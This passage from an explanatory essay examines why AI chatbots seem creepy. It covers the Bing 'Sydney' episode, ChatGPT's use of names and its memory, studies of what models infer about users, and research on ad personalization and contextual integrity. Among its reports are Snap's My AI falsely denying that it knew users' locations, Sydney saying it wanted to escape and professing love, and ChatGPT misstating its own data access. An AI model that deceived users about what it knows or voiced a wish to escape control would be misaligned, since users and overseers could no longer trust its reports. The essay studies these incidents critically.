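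The false denial also created some risk, because a user who wanted to keep their location private and believed the chatbot would have had no reason to change their settings. The published accounts contain no sign that this hurt anyone, but it was still a real fault, and Snap could confirm it by comparing the replies with the chatbot's instructions.

Users may have found the exchange creepy because the chatbot contradicted itself or because they learned that it knew where they were. An experiment could separate these explanations by having one chatbot admit that it knows the user's city and another deny it, before both recommend the same restaurant.

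### Bing becomes Sydney

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, had a two-hour conversation with the chatbot. As Fortune (2023) recounts, it wrote that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it was in love with Roose, and that he was "not happily married". The conversation left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", according to Mollman (2023).

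Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into replies that did not fit its intended tone. Microsoft gave two causes, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*: long chats can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes mirrors the tone of the person writing to it.

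Both causes fit how language models work. A model produces each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far, so an emotional exchange gives it more emotional text to continue. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares this to improvised theater. On this view, the declaration of love was weak evidence that the chatbot loved Roose or had any plan to escape.

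Roose's unease was still a response to a real fault. Microsoft's product did not keep to its intended tone in long conversations. The word "provoked" puts some of the blame on users for this weakness, which testers could have looked for. There may also have been earlier warnings, since Fortune's headline indicates that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had rattled users before the launch.

Microsoft responded by limiting chats to five turns per session and 50 per day. It said that most people found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit kept users away from the conditions that caused the problem but did not show that the model had improved, so a drop in complaints afterwards would have been hard to interpret.

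### ChatGPT and people's names

In April 2025, some users complained on social media that ChatGPT had started using their names, NDTV reported. One had seen it write that "Daniel" was working through a problem when the chatbot was doing the work. Some people blamed a feature OpenAI had introduced about a week earlier, which let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats.

A month later, the software developer Simon Willison found a simpler possible source. He asked ChatGPT to print the information about him that it received at the start of each chat. One line said that he had not stated what he liked to be called, but that the name on his account was Simon Willison (Willison, 2025, *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*). ChatGPT generated the printout, so it could contain errors, but it also listed details such as his app version, which would have been hard for the model to invent.

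This makes the account a likely source of the names, although Willison was not investigating those complaints. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT began using the names when it did, and OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change publicly.

In *Stop using my personal name*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that ChatGPT had started putting the name from their billing account into code and documents. They ask sarcastically whether their credit card and phone number will be next. Willison's printout gives some reason to doubt that, since its account details include his subscription plan but no payment information. The complaint about documents is more serious because the harm could go beyond unease if someone shared a file without noticing their full name in it and revealed their identity.

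When the same user asked ChatGPT how to stop it, ChatGPT replied that they could not fully disable its access to their name because of how their workspace was set up. That answer may be wrong. ChatGPT couldn't tell Willison how to opt out of the new memory feature, but he later found a setting that turned it off. My AI had also given a wrong answer about its own data access. A chatbot's answer about what it can see is worth recording, but an investigator should check it against the settings, the account and the company's logs.

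Settings can be misleading too. OpenAI says that turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats if the user turns memory back on. A user who turned memory off in March and back on in June might see a detail from February and conclude that ChatGPT had ignored the setting. To check whether it had, OpenAI would need the dates of both changes and of the original chat.

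## When the cause is what the AI knows or infers

Alice complained about a claim the chatbot made about her, while Ben complained about the sigh. To find the cause, the company has to determine whether the words "given your health" came from something she wrote, something the product stored, or something the model guessed.

### From a stated fact to an inference

Monteiro and colleagues illustrate the route with a user who wants help with a sick-leave note. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client some work tonight. Software extracts those facts, then infers that she may feel pressure to work while sick and may have an ongoing health problem, neither of which she stated.

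Dash and colleagues found that the first step usually happens without a request from the user. Some users don't know that it happens. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, 15 of 20 participants knew that information could carry over between ChatGPT conversations, but only 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

The second step also depends on knowledge from outside the conversation. In another of Monteiro and colleagues' examples, a model estimates that a user who works as a software engineer at Google earns $180,000 to $250,000, based on what large technology companies usually pay. That estimate may be sensible for Google engineers in general but wrong for this user.

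People find it hard to foresee what a language model can infer from a piece of writing. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested 240 American adults, who each read four short comments and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes, such as the writer's age, occupation or place of birth. Each comment gave away one of the eight. Participants spotted the right one 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). One comment mentioned turning 30 and driving people around, from which a model could infer that the writer was a taxi driver. People who often used chatbots did no better than people who rarely did.

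Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. One participant hid a writer's education by changing "MBA" to "degree", while another kept "MBA" and cut a different word. Even people who know what a model has inferred may not see which words revealed it.

The participants also made the opposite mistake, expecting models to infer things the comments did not reveal. They read synthetic comments rather than their own, and the survey had told them to look for inferences. Someone planning a weekend trip isn't looking for inferences, so they may well surprise people more in ordinary use.

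An inference is covert if a system makes or uses it when the user hasn't been told about it and has no reason to expect it. If most users can't foresee what a model will infer, many inferences will be covert unless the company tells users about them.

### Eighteen people and their own chat histories

Monteiro and colleagues studied how people react when they see inferences about themselves. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, who uploaded their exported chat histories to a research tool called the Reflective Layer. For each person, the tool processed up to four user messages from each of up to 100 recent conversations. One OpenAI model extracted facts from the messages, and a stronger one drew conclusions from those facts. The tool produced an average of 411 inferences per participant, from an average of 208 messages.

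After browsing the results for 15 to 20 minutes, each participant picked six inferences that stood out, one from each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals. The tool then added one more from each category, choosing the remaining inference it had scored as most sensitive. One person had only a single inference about relationships, so the total was 215 instead of 216.

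Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with six statements about each inference. The statements were that the inference was accurate, captured something meaningful about them, would be valuable for the system to know, felt like a violation of personal boundaries (intrusiveness), was unexpected (surprise), and was one they were comfortable with the system having made.

Participants were comfortable most of the time. The average comfort rating was 3.97, even though the selection favored striking and sensitive inferences. On a separate questionnaire about their feelings, "interested" averaged 4.33 and "afraid" 1.72. One participant said the tool was almost like a journal because it brought out patterns that were hard to see in the chats themselves.

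But 14 of the 18 rated their comfort with at least one inference 1 or 2. One woman read an inference about how she persevered under strain, which the tool had tied to caregiving and intensive coursework. It reminded her of those struggles, and she was taken aback by how much she had shared with OpenAI.

### Intrusive and surprising

Comfort varied with both intrusiveness and surprise:

- Inferences that were neither intrusive nor surprising (82 of them) had an average comfort rating of 4.82.
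- Inferences that were intrusive but expected (12) averaged 3.17.
- Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising (23) averaged 1.74. Monteiro and colleagues call this group the "creepy corner".

The other 98 inferences fell outside these groups, and the paper gives no average for those that were surprising but not intrusive. However, a statistical model of the ratings estimates the effects of surprise and intrusiveness separately. Each extra point of surprise cut the odds of a higher comfort rating by about three-quarters when intrusiveness was held constant, and each extra point of intrusiveness cut them by about four-fifths when surprise was held constant. So both seem to matter, though the model doesn't show that the combination is worse than the two effects added together.

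The link between intrusiveness and discomfort is to be expected, because the two statements measure nearly the same thing. Someone who agrees that an inference violates their boundaries is unlikely to say they are comfortable with it. The link with surprise is more informative because a surprise can be pleasant. But the researchers did not vary how surprised participants were, for example by warning half of them what the tool would infer, so the evidence that surprise causes discomfort is only correlational.

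The interviews give some idea of what surprise adds. Participants objected to what the system knew when an inference was only intrusive, but asked how it could have known when the inference was also surprising. Fifteen of the 18 raised this second concern. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" in response to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated. She hadn't expected her earlier chats to lead there, though she didn't say that the inference was wrong or that she regretted anything she had written. Participants also wondered what else the system could infer, how long it would keep the results and who might use them.

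This fits the ambiguous-threat account of creepiness fairly well. If Alice knows the chatbot is repeating something she told it last week, she has a rough idea of what else it might bring up. If she can't tell where the information came from, she doesn't know what else to expect, and medical records may seem as likely a source as an old email.

But the study can't confirm that account, because participants rated their comfort and didn't fill in any of the creepiness scales. The researchers chose the name "creepy corner", though a few participants used the word themselves. One said she could put aside being "a little creeped out" by the chatbot's memory if it saved her time.

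The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. They rated their familiarity at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and 15 of the 18 used language models daily. People who are very worried about privacy may be less willing to upload their chats to a research tool, so the public might be less comfortable than this sample. The inferences came from the researchers' software, and OpenAI may not make or keep the same ones. Participants also knew they were about to see inferences, whereas Alice saw hers unexpectedly while planning a trip.

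### Wrong inferences and unwanted ones

Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, and only 15 of those made them uncomfortable. They rated about 34 as inaccurate, and 22 of those made them uncomfortable. That is roughly two-thirds of the inaccurate inferences, compared with one in eleven of the accurate ones.

In this small sample, discomfort was a fairly good sign that the system had got something wrong. It is hard to know how far to trust this, because participants judged the accuracy themselves, and some may have rejected an inference as false because they disliked it. An error isn't necessarily a norm violation or a harm, but a company can often check whether the system made an error, so that is a good place to start.

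Many of the errors arose because the tool treated everything in a chat as information about the user. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Another had brainstormed for a course called acting for business, and the tool inferred an interest in acting. A third had asked about something once, and the tool inferred a habit. Some inferences came from the chats of another person who used the same account. If Alice once asked the chatbot about her mother's arthritis, a later reply that says "given your health" might be based on her mother's condition.

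The accurate inferences that made participants uncomfortable tended to involve emotional topics, identity or confidential work. One participant felt that an inference about legal records and gender identity was a bit of a violation, especially in the current political climate. Another did not want people to learn what was new in their unpublished research.

More often, however, participants objected to accurate inferences that they did not think the system needed. Twelve of the 18 described inferences that fell outside what they mainly used ChatGPT for, and nine questioned whether the system had any use for the information. Only five objected because the content was sensitive. One participant, who mostly used ChatGPT for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Participants in *Biased or Personalized?* similarly preferred memory tied to a project over memory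 about them as people.

A similar problem occurs with facts that users have stated outright. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* was happily singing karaoke when an AI companion asked if she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days before. Another wanted an iced drink to cool down and got a reminder not to have anything cold. Both companions remembered correctly but didn't account for what was happening at the time. Alice's objection is closest to these, because she said she would not have minded the remark in another email about sick leave.

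Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted wrong inferences corrected, and one wished she could tell the chatbot that it was wrong and that she had only asked once. When an inference was accurate, they often wanted the system to be able to keep it but not use it everywhere or pass it on. Some wanted inferences to expire when the task was over. The researchers argue that a single opt-out switch doesn't fit these requests well, but they did not test any controls.

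An investigator should therefore ask whether the claim is true before offering to delete it. If Alice has asthma and finds reminders useful when she plans exercise, deleting the entry would remove something she wants. If she only had a fever for two days, hiding the entry without deleting it would preserve a mistake that could affect later answers.

### Who uses the inference

Participants also rated, out of 5, how comfortable they were with three uses of each inference. The average was 3.75 for the AI platform improving later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers choosing ads, and 2.34 for third-party tools acting for the user, such as by scheduling an appointment. Participants rated the same 215 inferences for each use, so the drop of more than a point from the first use to the other two can't be due to the inferences' content.

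Even the nine participants with the highest privacy concern gave the platform an average comfort rating of 3.56. One said that help with writing emails mattered more to them than the intrusion on their personal boundaries, and that they had agreed to that exchange. They had made no such agreement with advertisers. Participants were more comfortable with the platform using an inference if they found it useful, but once the researchers accounted for the other ratings, usefulness was unrelated to comfort with advertisers using it.

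Participants were also more comfortable with the platform using inferences about their interests (4.17) than inferences about their relationships (3.11). Some worried that advertisers could exploit weaknesses such as a health condition. Some wanted to approve each action a tool took for them.

Each statement in this comparison named both a recipient and a purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people disliked advertisers themselves or the use of inferences to sell things. About half of the participants also found the idea of a third-party tool that takes actions too abstract. Participants gave advertisers and action-taking tools the same rating for 137 of the 215 inferences, so the small difference between 2.58 and 2.34 doesn't mean much.

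Platforms and advertisers are also less separate than the study's questions suggest, since Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced ads based on the context of conversations. The study did not ask about employers, the recipients Alice fears. A remark from the chatbot would by itself be a minor matter for her if nobody else could see the reason for it, but it would be serious if her manager could.

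### Earlier research on personalized ads

Advertisers drew similar complaints long before chatbots could remember anyone. For *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy* (2012), Ur, Leon and colleagues interviewed 48 people in Pittsburgh about ads based on browsing history. Thirty-one said tailored ads were useful to them, and 41 mentioned privacy when asked about drawbacks. One called the practice "creepy but clever". Another searched for furniture one night, saw her ads fill up with furniture the next day, and wondered how "they" knew.

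People's answers to that question were often wrong. Some thought that tracking their browsing was only theoretically possible, when it was already common. But 26 participants believed that cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, could collect their name and address, and Ur and colleagues found that participants generally thought advertisers collected more than they did. Advertisers' inferences could also be wrong. One woman, whose job involved investigating sexual homicides, began getting explicit ads after doing searches for her job.

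The interviewees gave their overall opinions after watching a seven-minute *Wall Street Journal* video about tracking, which may have influenced their answers. Interviews also can't separate the effect of a personalized ad from the effect of learning about hidden data collection. Researchers later ran two sets of experiments to try to separate these effects.

In *Unraveling the personalization paradox* (2015), Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues first tested real Facebook ads for a financial services brand. Targeting people who liked financial services raised the click-through rate from 0.017% to 0.077%. When the ad also reflected their age, gender and location, the rate fell to 0.032%. The pattern for a dog food brand was similar but weaker. People may have disliked so much personalization or discovering what Facebook knew, and this test could not distinguish between the two.

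So the team ran an experiment in which 120 people read a newspaper article reporting either that Facebook users knew the company used their data to personalize ads, or that they did not know. The participants then imagined messaging a friend on Facebook about a car loan and seeing an ad loosely or closely related to the message. They rated, from 1 to 7, how interested they were in clicking the ad and how vulnerable it made them feel.

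| What the article said about data collection | Interest in clicking, less personal ad | Interest in clicking, more personal ad | Vulnerability, less personal ad | Vulnerability, more personal ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users know about it | 2.67 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Users don't know about it | 2.94 | 3.16 | 3.66 | 4.62 |

When data collection was open, the more personal ad raised interest by 1.7 points and did not make people feel significantly more vulnerable. The same ad made people feel about one point more vulnerable when collection was covert, and their interest barely changed. This is decent evidence that the problem was covert collection rather than personalization itself. But covert collection only removed the benefit of the more personal ad and did not make it less attractive than the less personal one.

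The experiment is also a reason to be careful about what we conclude from unease. Facebook's real practices and the imagined message to the friend were the same for everyone. The article changed only beliefs about what users knew, and that changed how vulnerable participants felt.

A second experiment by Aguirre and colleagues, with 194 people, compared ads on Facebook with ads on the news site CNN, which participants trusted a little more. On Facebook, the more personal ad again raised interest significantly only when data collection was open, while on CNN it did so whether collection was open or covert. But the difference between the two sites was not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a trusted site makes covert collection acceptable. Both experiments also used an imaginary purchase, and people may behave differently when they really need a loan.

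In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) asked 149 people to rate 30 ways Facebook might choose ads, from 1 (should not use) to 7 (should use). Practices using data from the same website averaged 4.58, compared with 3.05 for those using data from other websites. Practices using facts that people had stated about themselves averaged 4.08, compared with 3.11 for those using inferences about them.

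The researchers compare these preferences to ordinary manners. A woman may be happy to tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight, but she would probably mind if one told the other. She would probably also mind if a friend who didn't know guessed it out loud, even correctly.

They then tested whether these preferences affect how people respond to an ad. In one experiment, 449 people browsed a list of movies, either inside the survey or on a separate website, and then saw the same ad for an invented online bookstore. Some saw no explanation beside the ad, while others read that it was based on their clicks on the same site or on another site, depending on where they had browsed. Interest in the store averaged 3.87 out of 7 with no explanation, 3.56 with the same-site explanation, and 2.83 with the other-site explanation. In a similar experiment with 348 people and an ad for an art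 gallery, interest averaged 2.96 with no explanation, 3.10 among people told that the ad used information they had stated, and 2.52 among people told that it used inferences about them.

These effects are modest. The gap between the two sources of clicks was about 0.4 standard deviations, and the gap between stated and inferred information was slightly smaller. The gallery experiment gives better evidence about the cause, because Kim and colleagues changed only the explanation. In the bookstore experiment, where people browsed also differed, which may account for part of the gap. Separate groups also expected ads based on information from the acceptable and unacceptable sources to fit their needs about equally well. So, as in Aguirre and colleagues' work, people objected to how the company got the information, not to personalization itself.

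Kim and colleagues also ran a field test with 9,079 users of a loyalty program's website. Telling users that recommendations were based on their clicks on the site, instead of just labeling them "Recommended", increased the click rate slightly, from about 9% to 10%. People evidently don't always mind being reminded that a company tracks them.

These results seem to conflict with those of Monteiro and colleagues, whose participants were mostly comfortable with inferences. The difference is probably that Kim and colleagues asked about advertising. When Monteiro and colleagues asked about advertisers, comfort also fell below the midpoint of the scale. A chatbot's inferences can give people better answers, whereas an advertiser's mostly help to sell something. But the two studies used different people, questions and scales, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

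### Measuring the gap in Alice's case

A complaint that a system knew too much is good evidence that the system did, or at least seemed to do, something the user didn't expect. It is much weaker evidence about who was at fault. Alice could have forgotten something she said or misunderstood a setting, or the company could have used her information in a way few customers would expect. Any of these could produce the same remark and the same rating of 4 out of 5.

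To measure the gap, the company would work backward from the reply. It would check whether the product had added a stored memory or an old chat to the prompt, then find the message the memory came from. If Alice wrote "I have asthma, please remember this" in March, the gap is small, though she may not have expected the chatbot to use that fact for travel plans. If the only source is an email about a two-day fever, the system has treated a brief illness as a lasting condition. If there is no source, the model may have added "given your health" because it is a common phrase in travel advice.

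A suggestion to take short walks does Alice very little harm, even if it rests on a wrong inference. The same inference could harm her more if the chatbot also used it to advise her against applying for a demanding job, or if someone at her employer could read it. The company can look up which later replies used the entry and who had access to it, without knowing how creepy Alice found the original remark.

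## Checking whether a norm was broken

Suppose the company traces "given your health" to Alice's sick-leave email. She had mentioned a fever, and the chatbot's software saved a note that she had a health condition. The company now knows what caused the remark, but not whether saving or using the note broke a rule or a reasonable expectation. Alice called the remark "creepy", which sounds like an accusation. If she meant that someone behaved badly, she was claiming that a norm was broken, and the company can check that claim. If she meant only that the remark unsettled her, the company has to look beyond her complaint for the relevant norm.

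### Whether creepiness is a moral judgment

Fischer and Fredericks (2020), in *The Creeps as a Moral Emotion*, argue that feeling creeped out by a person is a moral response. They call an emotion fitting when it represents its object accurately, as fear does when a dog is dangerous. On their account, the creeps is fitting if and only if it responds to an agent's activity that is insensitive to basic moral considerations, such as other people's well-being.

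Fischer and Fredericks conclude that creepy people don't properly register the considerations that hold others back, which also makes it hard to guess what they will do. They reach this conclusion partly by distinguishing the creeps from other emotions. Tornadoes are confusing and terrifying but not creepy, so the creeps can't just be fear of an uncertain danger. Rotten flesh is disgusting but not unpredictable. Anger makes people want to confront someone, whereas the creeps make them shrink away.

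In one of their examples, a passenger boards an empty subway car at night and sits right up against you. When you ask him to move, he slowly turns, grins and asks whether he is making you uncomfortable. In one variation, the passenger apologizes and explains that travelers in her small town always sit together. In another, he is hiding from bullies and has told them that you are a family friend. The creeps are a fitting response only to the man who grins, but you might well feel them in the other two versions until the passenger explained.

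Alice is in the same position until the company explains where the remark came from. Fischer and Fredericks accept that the feeling can be wrong. They compare it to an early warning system, in which a false alarm is often better than a missed threat. They think people who have the feeling should stay open to new evidence.

Fischer and Fredericks hold that moral insensitivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for wrongdoing, so even a fitting feeling of creepiness wouldn't prove that anyone had done wrong. A conscientious person can do wrong when facing a dilemma, and someone who peers furtively around corners may show insensitivity without wronging anyone.

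In *Creeped Out*, Bernstein and Nolan object that this account includes some actions that aren't creepy and excludes some that are. A dry cleaner who cheats on taxes with no concern for the consequences is insensitive to a moral norm, but people who find out are more likely to be infuriated than creeped out. An armed robber is so blatantly immoral that he is horrifying rather than creepy. Bernstein and Nolan also imagine a friend who gradually comes to look like Marilyn Monroe through repeated plastic surgery. They find her behavior creepy, even though they think she breaks no moral norm, and perhaps only a social or aesthetic one.

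Fischer and Fredericks partly answer the robber example by saying that someone in danger may have good reason to feel fear instead of the creeps, even if the creeps would also be fitting. The tax-cheating dry cleaner is harder for them to explain. They describe the stereotypical embezzler as misguided rather than insensitive, but the dry cleaner doesn't care at all. They could consistently say that anyone who finds the Monroe surgery creepy is mistaken, but if they treat every counterexample as a mistake, it is hard to see what could count against their theory.

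Bernstein and Nolan argue that something is creepy if it tends to creep out appropriate observers in suitable circumstances. They compare this to humor, where people sometimes laugh at things that aren't funny and miss things that are. They don't specify who the appropriate observers are, and they suspect nobody can do so without relying on the idea of creepiness itself. They also think some people can be more easily creeped out than others without anyone being at fault. So Alice's reaction could be apt even if nobody had broken a norm.

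The accounts also differ about machines. Bernstein and Nolan's examples include spiders and a clown doll in a refrigerator, so on their view a chatbot could easily be creepy. For Fischer and Fredericks, a statue can be creepy in a non-moral way, but only an agent can be morally insensitive. They contrast people with thermometers, which are insensitive to air pressure without judging it. If a chatbot is more like a thermometer than a person, it can't be morally creepy, however personal its remarks are.

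People designed the memory feature, so the company doesn't have to settle what kind of thing a chatbot is. Fischer and Fredericks leave creepy institutions, especially those that use "big data", for later work. But they distinguish oblivious creeps, who don't notice how they affect others, from deliberate ones, who notice and don't care. The same distinction could apply to a product team. The team behind Alice's chatbot may never have considered that users might not want their health mentioned in travel plans, or it may have read complaints about this and ignored them.

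The team may also have worried about this, tried to keep health details out of the memory, and failed. By Fischer and Fredericks' standards, a sincere attempt that fails is usually not moral insensitivity, but it could still break a promise to Alice. So even on the account that ties creepiness most closely to morality, the company needs a separate test for whether it broke a norm.

### Following the information

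The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity provides such a test. She developed it to explain why people can reasonably object to uses of information they have already shared. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness hasn't agreed to let the doctor tell the patient's employer.

The first step of the test is to describe a flow of information in five parts: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms the person gave it. The next step is to compare the flow with what people normally expect in that setting. A mismatch is a reason to object to the new flow, but not a conclusive one, because a new practice can serve the setting's purposes better than the old one did. The last step is to ask who benefits from the change, who is worse off, and whether it helps with what the person came for.

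In the original flow, Alice told the chatbot about her fever so it could help her ask her manager for a day off. The table compares three things the company might do with that information afterward.

| | Improving the next email | Storing a health condition | Passing it to an advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose information | Alice's | Alice's | Alice's |
| Sender | Alice | Software that writes a note about her | The chatbot company |
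| Recipient | The chatbot, for a similar task | Any later chat that uses the note | An outside business |
| Type | She had a fever this week | She has a health condition | She has a health condition |
| Terms | Help with messages to her manager | Open-ended use in unrelated tasks | Use for selling her things |

Suppose Alice returns a few days later and asks the chatbot for an email about catching up on work. If it mentions her sick leave, the flow of information has barely changed, and she has already said that she wouldn't mind. The mention could break a norm if she had chosen a setting that ruled it out. OpenAI says, for example, that temporary chats in ChatGPT don't create or update memories. Using a detail from a temporary chat in a later email would break the terms on which the user shared it, even if it improved the email.

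Storing a health condition changes more. Alice reported a fever, and the software recorded it as something that sounds lasting. She never sent that claim to anyone, and the note can now affect conversations that have nothing to do with work. If she had asthma, there would be a decent argument for the note, because it could make travel plans safer, though she should at least know it exists. A note about a two-day fever has no such benefit. The company would have good reason to conclude that it broke a reasonable expectation, even without a written rule about health.

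Passing the information to an advertiser is the clearest violation, since both the recipient and the purpose change and Alice gets little in return. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were much less comfortable with advertisers using inferences about them than with the chatbot platform doing so.

However, a health-related ad wouldn't prove that this had happened, because a chatbot company can choose the ad itself without giving the advertiser the conversation. OpenAI says ads in ChatGPT work this way, and that advertisers receive only aggregate counts of views and clicks. In that case the recipient stays the same, but the purpose changes from helping the user to selling her something. A click might also reveal what the user was discussing. If only people discussing asthma see an ad for inhalers, the advertiser can guess why a visitor arrived.

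It also matters which information ChatGPT uses to choose an ad. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that ads on the Free and Go plans depend on the topic of the current conversation, not on past chats or memories. But OpenAI says in its help pages that ChatGPT may also use past chats and memory when ad personalization is on. The user's settings may explain the difference, since with personalization off, ads are based only on the current chat. Region may matter too, because OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

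The rules have also changed quickly. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March. Someone investigating an ad therefore needs the rules and settings from the day the user saw it.

Alice was most afraid of her manager reading the chats. Whether that would break a norm depends on more than who receives the information. Alice wanted her manager to know she was ill, so she wrote the email, and she chose what to put in it and when to send it. If her manager read about the fever in a chat log instead, the same person would learn the same fact, but on terms Alice had not agreed to.

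The test is harder to apply to chatbots than these examples suggest, because people use the same chatbot as a secretary, a travel agent and something like a doctor. Those roles have different norms, and chatbots are too new to have settled norms of their own. A company can set a boundary by separating these uses within the product. For example, OpenAI gives ChatGPT Health, its feature for health questions, a separate memory. But Alice would probably have drafted her sick-leave email in an ordinary chat, so this wouldn't necessarily have helped her. Where norms are unclear, it is easier to check whether the company kept its own promises.

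### Checking ChatGPT's memory against OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's promise about health details goes back to February 2024, when it began testing memory. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) said users could let ChatGPT pick up details by itself, but that OpenAI was taking steps to steer it away from saving sensitive ones unless asked to.

The study of donated memories by Dash and colleagues is the most detailed published check of what ChatGPT did. Its 80 volunteers used their right under European data protection law to get copies of their data. The researchers then found every entry written by ChatGPT's memory tool and the message that triggered it. There were 2,050 entries, from 65 of the volunteers.

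Dash and colleagues see a gap between OpenAI's emphasis on user control and the small number of saved entries that users had requested, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's policy allowed ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked. The small number of requests therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke a promise, though it may show that many users misunderstood the feature.

The findings on sensitive information are more serious. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as defined by the GDPR, a broad category that includes names. About 7% contained data that the GDPR protects more strongly, such as information about health, religion or political views. Health information was the most common type, appearing in 61% of these more sensitive entries, or roughly 90. According to a copy of ChatGPT's instructions that Dash and colleagues cite, the memory tool was also not supposed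 to save short-lived facts. A note about Alice's fever would have broken both that instruction and the one about health.

It is less clear how many of these entries broke the rule, which had an exception for explicit requests. The study reports requests and health information as separate totals. Some of the health entries may be among the 84 that users asked for, since "remember that I'm diabetic" is a sensible thing to tell a chatbot. Users probably didn't ask for most of the health entries, but the totals can't rule out that they did.

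The keyword search for requests was also crude. It could have counted a question about how to save money as a request to save a memory, and missed a request such as "from now on, call me Sam". Dash and colleagues list only English trigger words, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages. If the search used only English words, the true share of requested memories could be well above 4%.

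GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled which entries contained sensitive data, and the researchers checked its labels against human annotators on only 100 entries, all in English. The labels may be good enough to show that sensitive entries exist, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about a category as small as 7%. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary entry in twenty, most of that category would be errors. It could also have missed many sensitive entries.

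The study's claim that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had said is weaker than it sounds. The figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories. When the researchers compared memories only with the message that triggered them, the share fell to 47%. A false memory can also score well on this measure, because a note that Alice has a lasting illness might contain only words she had used somewhere.

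Dash and colleagues also ran a better test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. Some memories rated unsupported may have been correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

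Most memories seem to have been fairly accurate, but an accurate memory can still break a norm. For example, a record of someone's medication is the kind of thing OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving unless the user asked.

The legal categories also leave out some very personal material. About half of the entries recorded the user's state of mind, such as wishes, plans or feelings. One said the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. European law doesn't give loneliness the special protection it gives health data, unless the loneliness counts as a health condition. Someone who mentioned it while asking for advice might still object to seeing it in an unrelated chat, and a company that checked only for legally sensitive data could miss this.

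A larger but less careful audit found broadly similar problems. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request for only 0.6% of them. Using GPT-5 for the labels, he classed 84 memories from 46 users as "highly sensitive", including a database username and password and a list of psychiatric drugs with exact doses. He read some of these entries himself, so they are good evidence that such memories exist, but he warns that the results may not be fully correct and need more manual checking.

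Garimella also found that 703 memories, from 205 users, identified other people, such as users' children, former partners and coworkers. These people had taken no part in the conversations and had no practical way to find the entries. This is why a contextual integrity analysis starts by identifying whose information it is. If Alice had mentioned her mother's arthritis, her mother would also have a stake in the note, even if Alice found it useful.

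### What has changed since the audits

Both audits examined the short notes that ChatGPT calls saved memories. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing them with a system that builds a broader picture of the user in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a process that combines information from many conversations and doesn't rely on explicit requests. OpenAI had introduced an early version in April 2025 to supplement saved memories.

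In the same announcement, OpenAI says the old system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip. This is hard to reconcile with the audits, which found very few such instructions. The system may have treated other things as strong cues, or OpenAI may have picked an unusually clear example.

The new system is supposed to keep memories current. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went there in July 2026. If this works for illnesses too, the system might change "Alice has a fever" to "Alice had a fever in May". It would then be less likely to treat a brief illness as a lasting condition, but it would still keep a health detail that Alice may have expected it to delete.

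It has also become harder for users to check what ChatGPT has stored about them. They can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI says it may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". Someone who doesn't find a health condition in the summary can't conclude that ChatGPT has no record of it. To find out, OpenAI would have to search the underlying chats and memories.

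The promise about health details has also become less clear, because one of OpenAI's help pages still repeats it while the main memory page has only a warning. Both pages can be right, because training makes a behavior less likely without preventing it every time. But users who had read only one of the pages would expect different things depending on which one it was. For a complaint like Alice's, the company should judge its conduct against what it told users on the day she wrote the email.

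### Phones that seem to listen

Sometimes a person correctly senses a problem but is mistaken about what the system did. My AI's false denial about location was one example, and the belief that phones listen to conversations to target ads may be another. Typically, someone talks about a product with a friend, sees an ad for it soon after, and concludes that an app was using the microphone.

For *Panoptispy* (2018), Elleen Pan and colleagues, mostly at Northeastern University, examined 17,260 Android apps. They checked which apps could use the camera and microphone, then ran many of them automatically and inspected the data the apps sent. They found no app secretly recording and sending sound, but they did find a food-delivery app that sent video of what users did on its screen to an analytics company. People worried about the microphone would have had no reason to suspect this.

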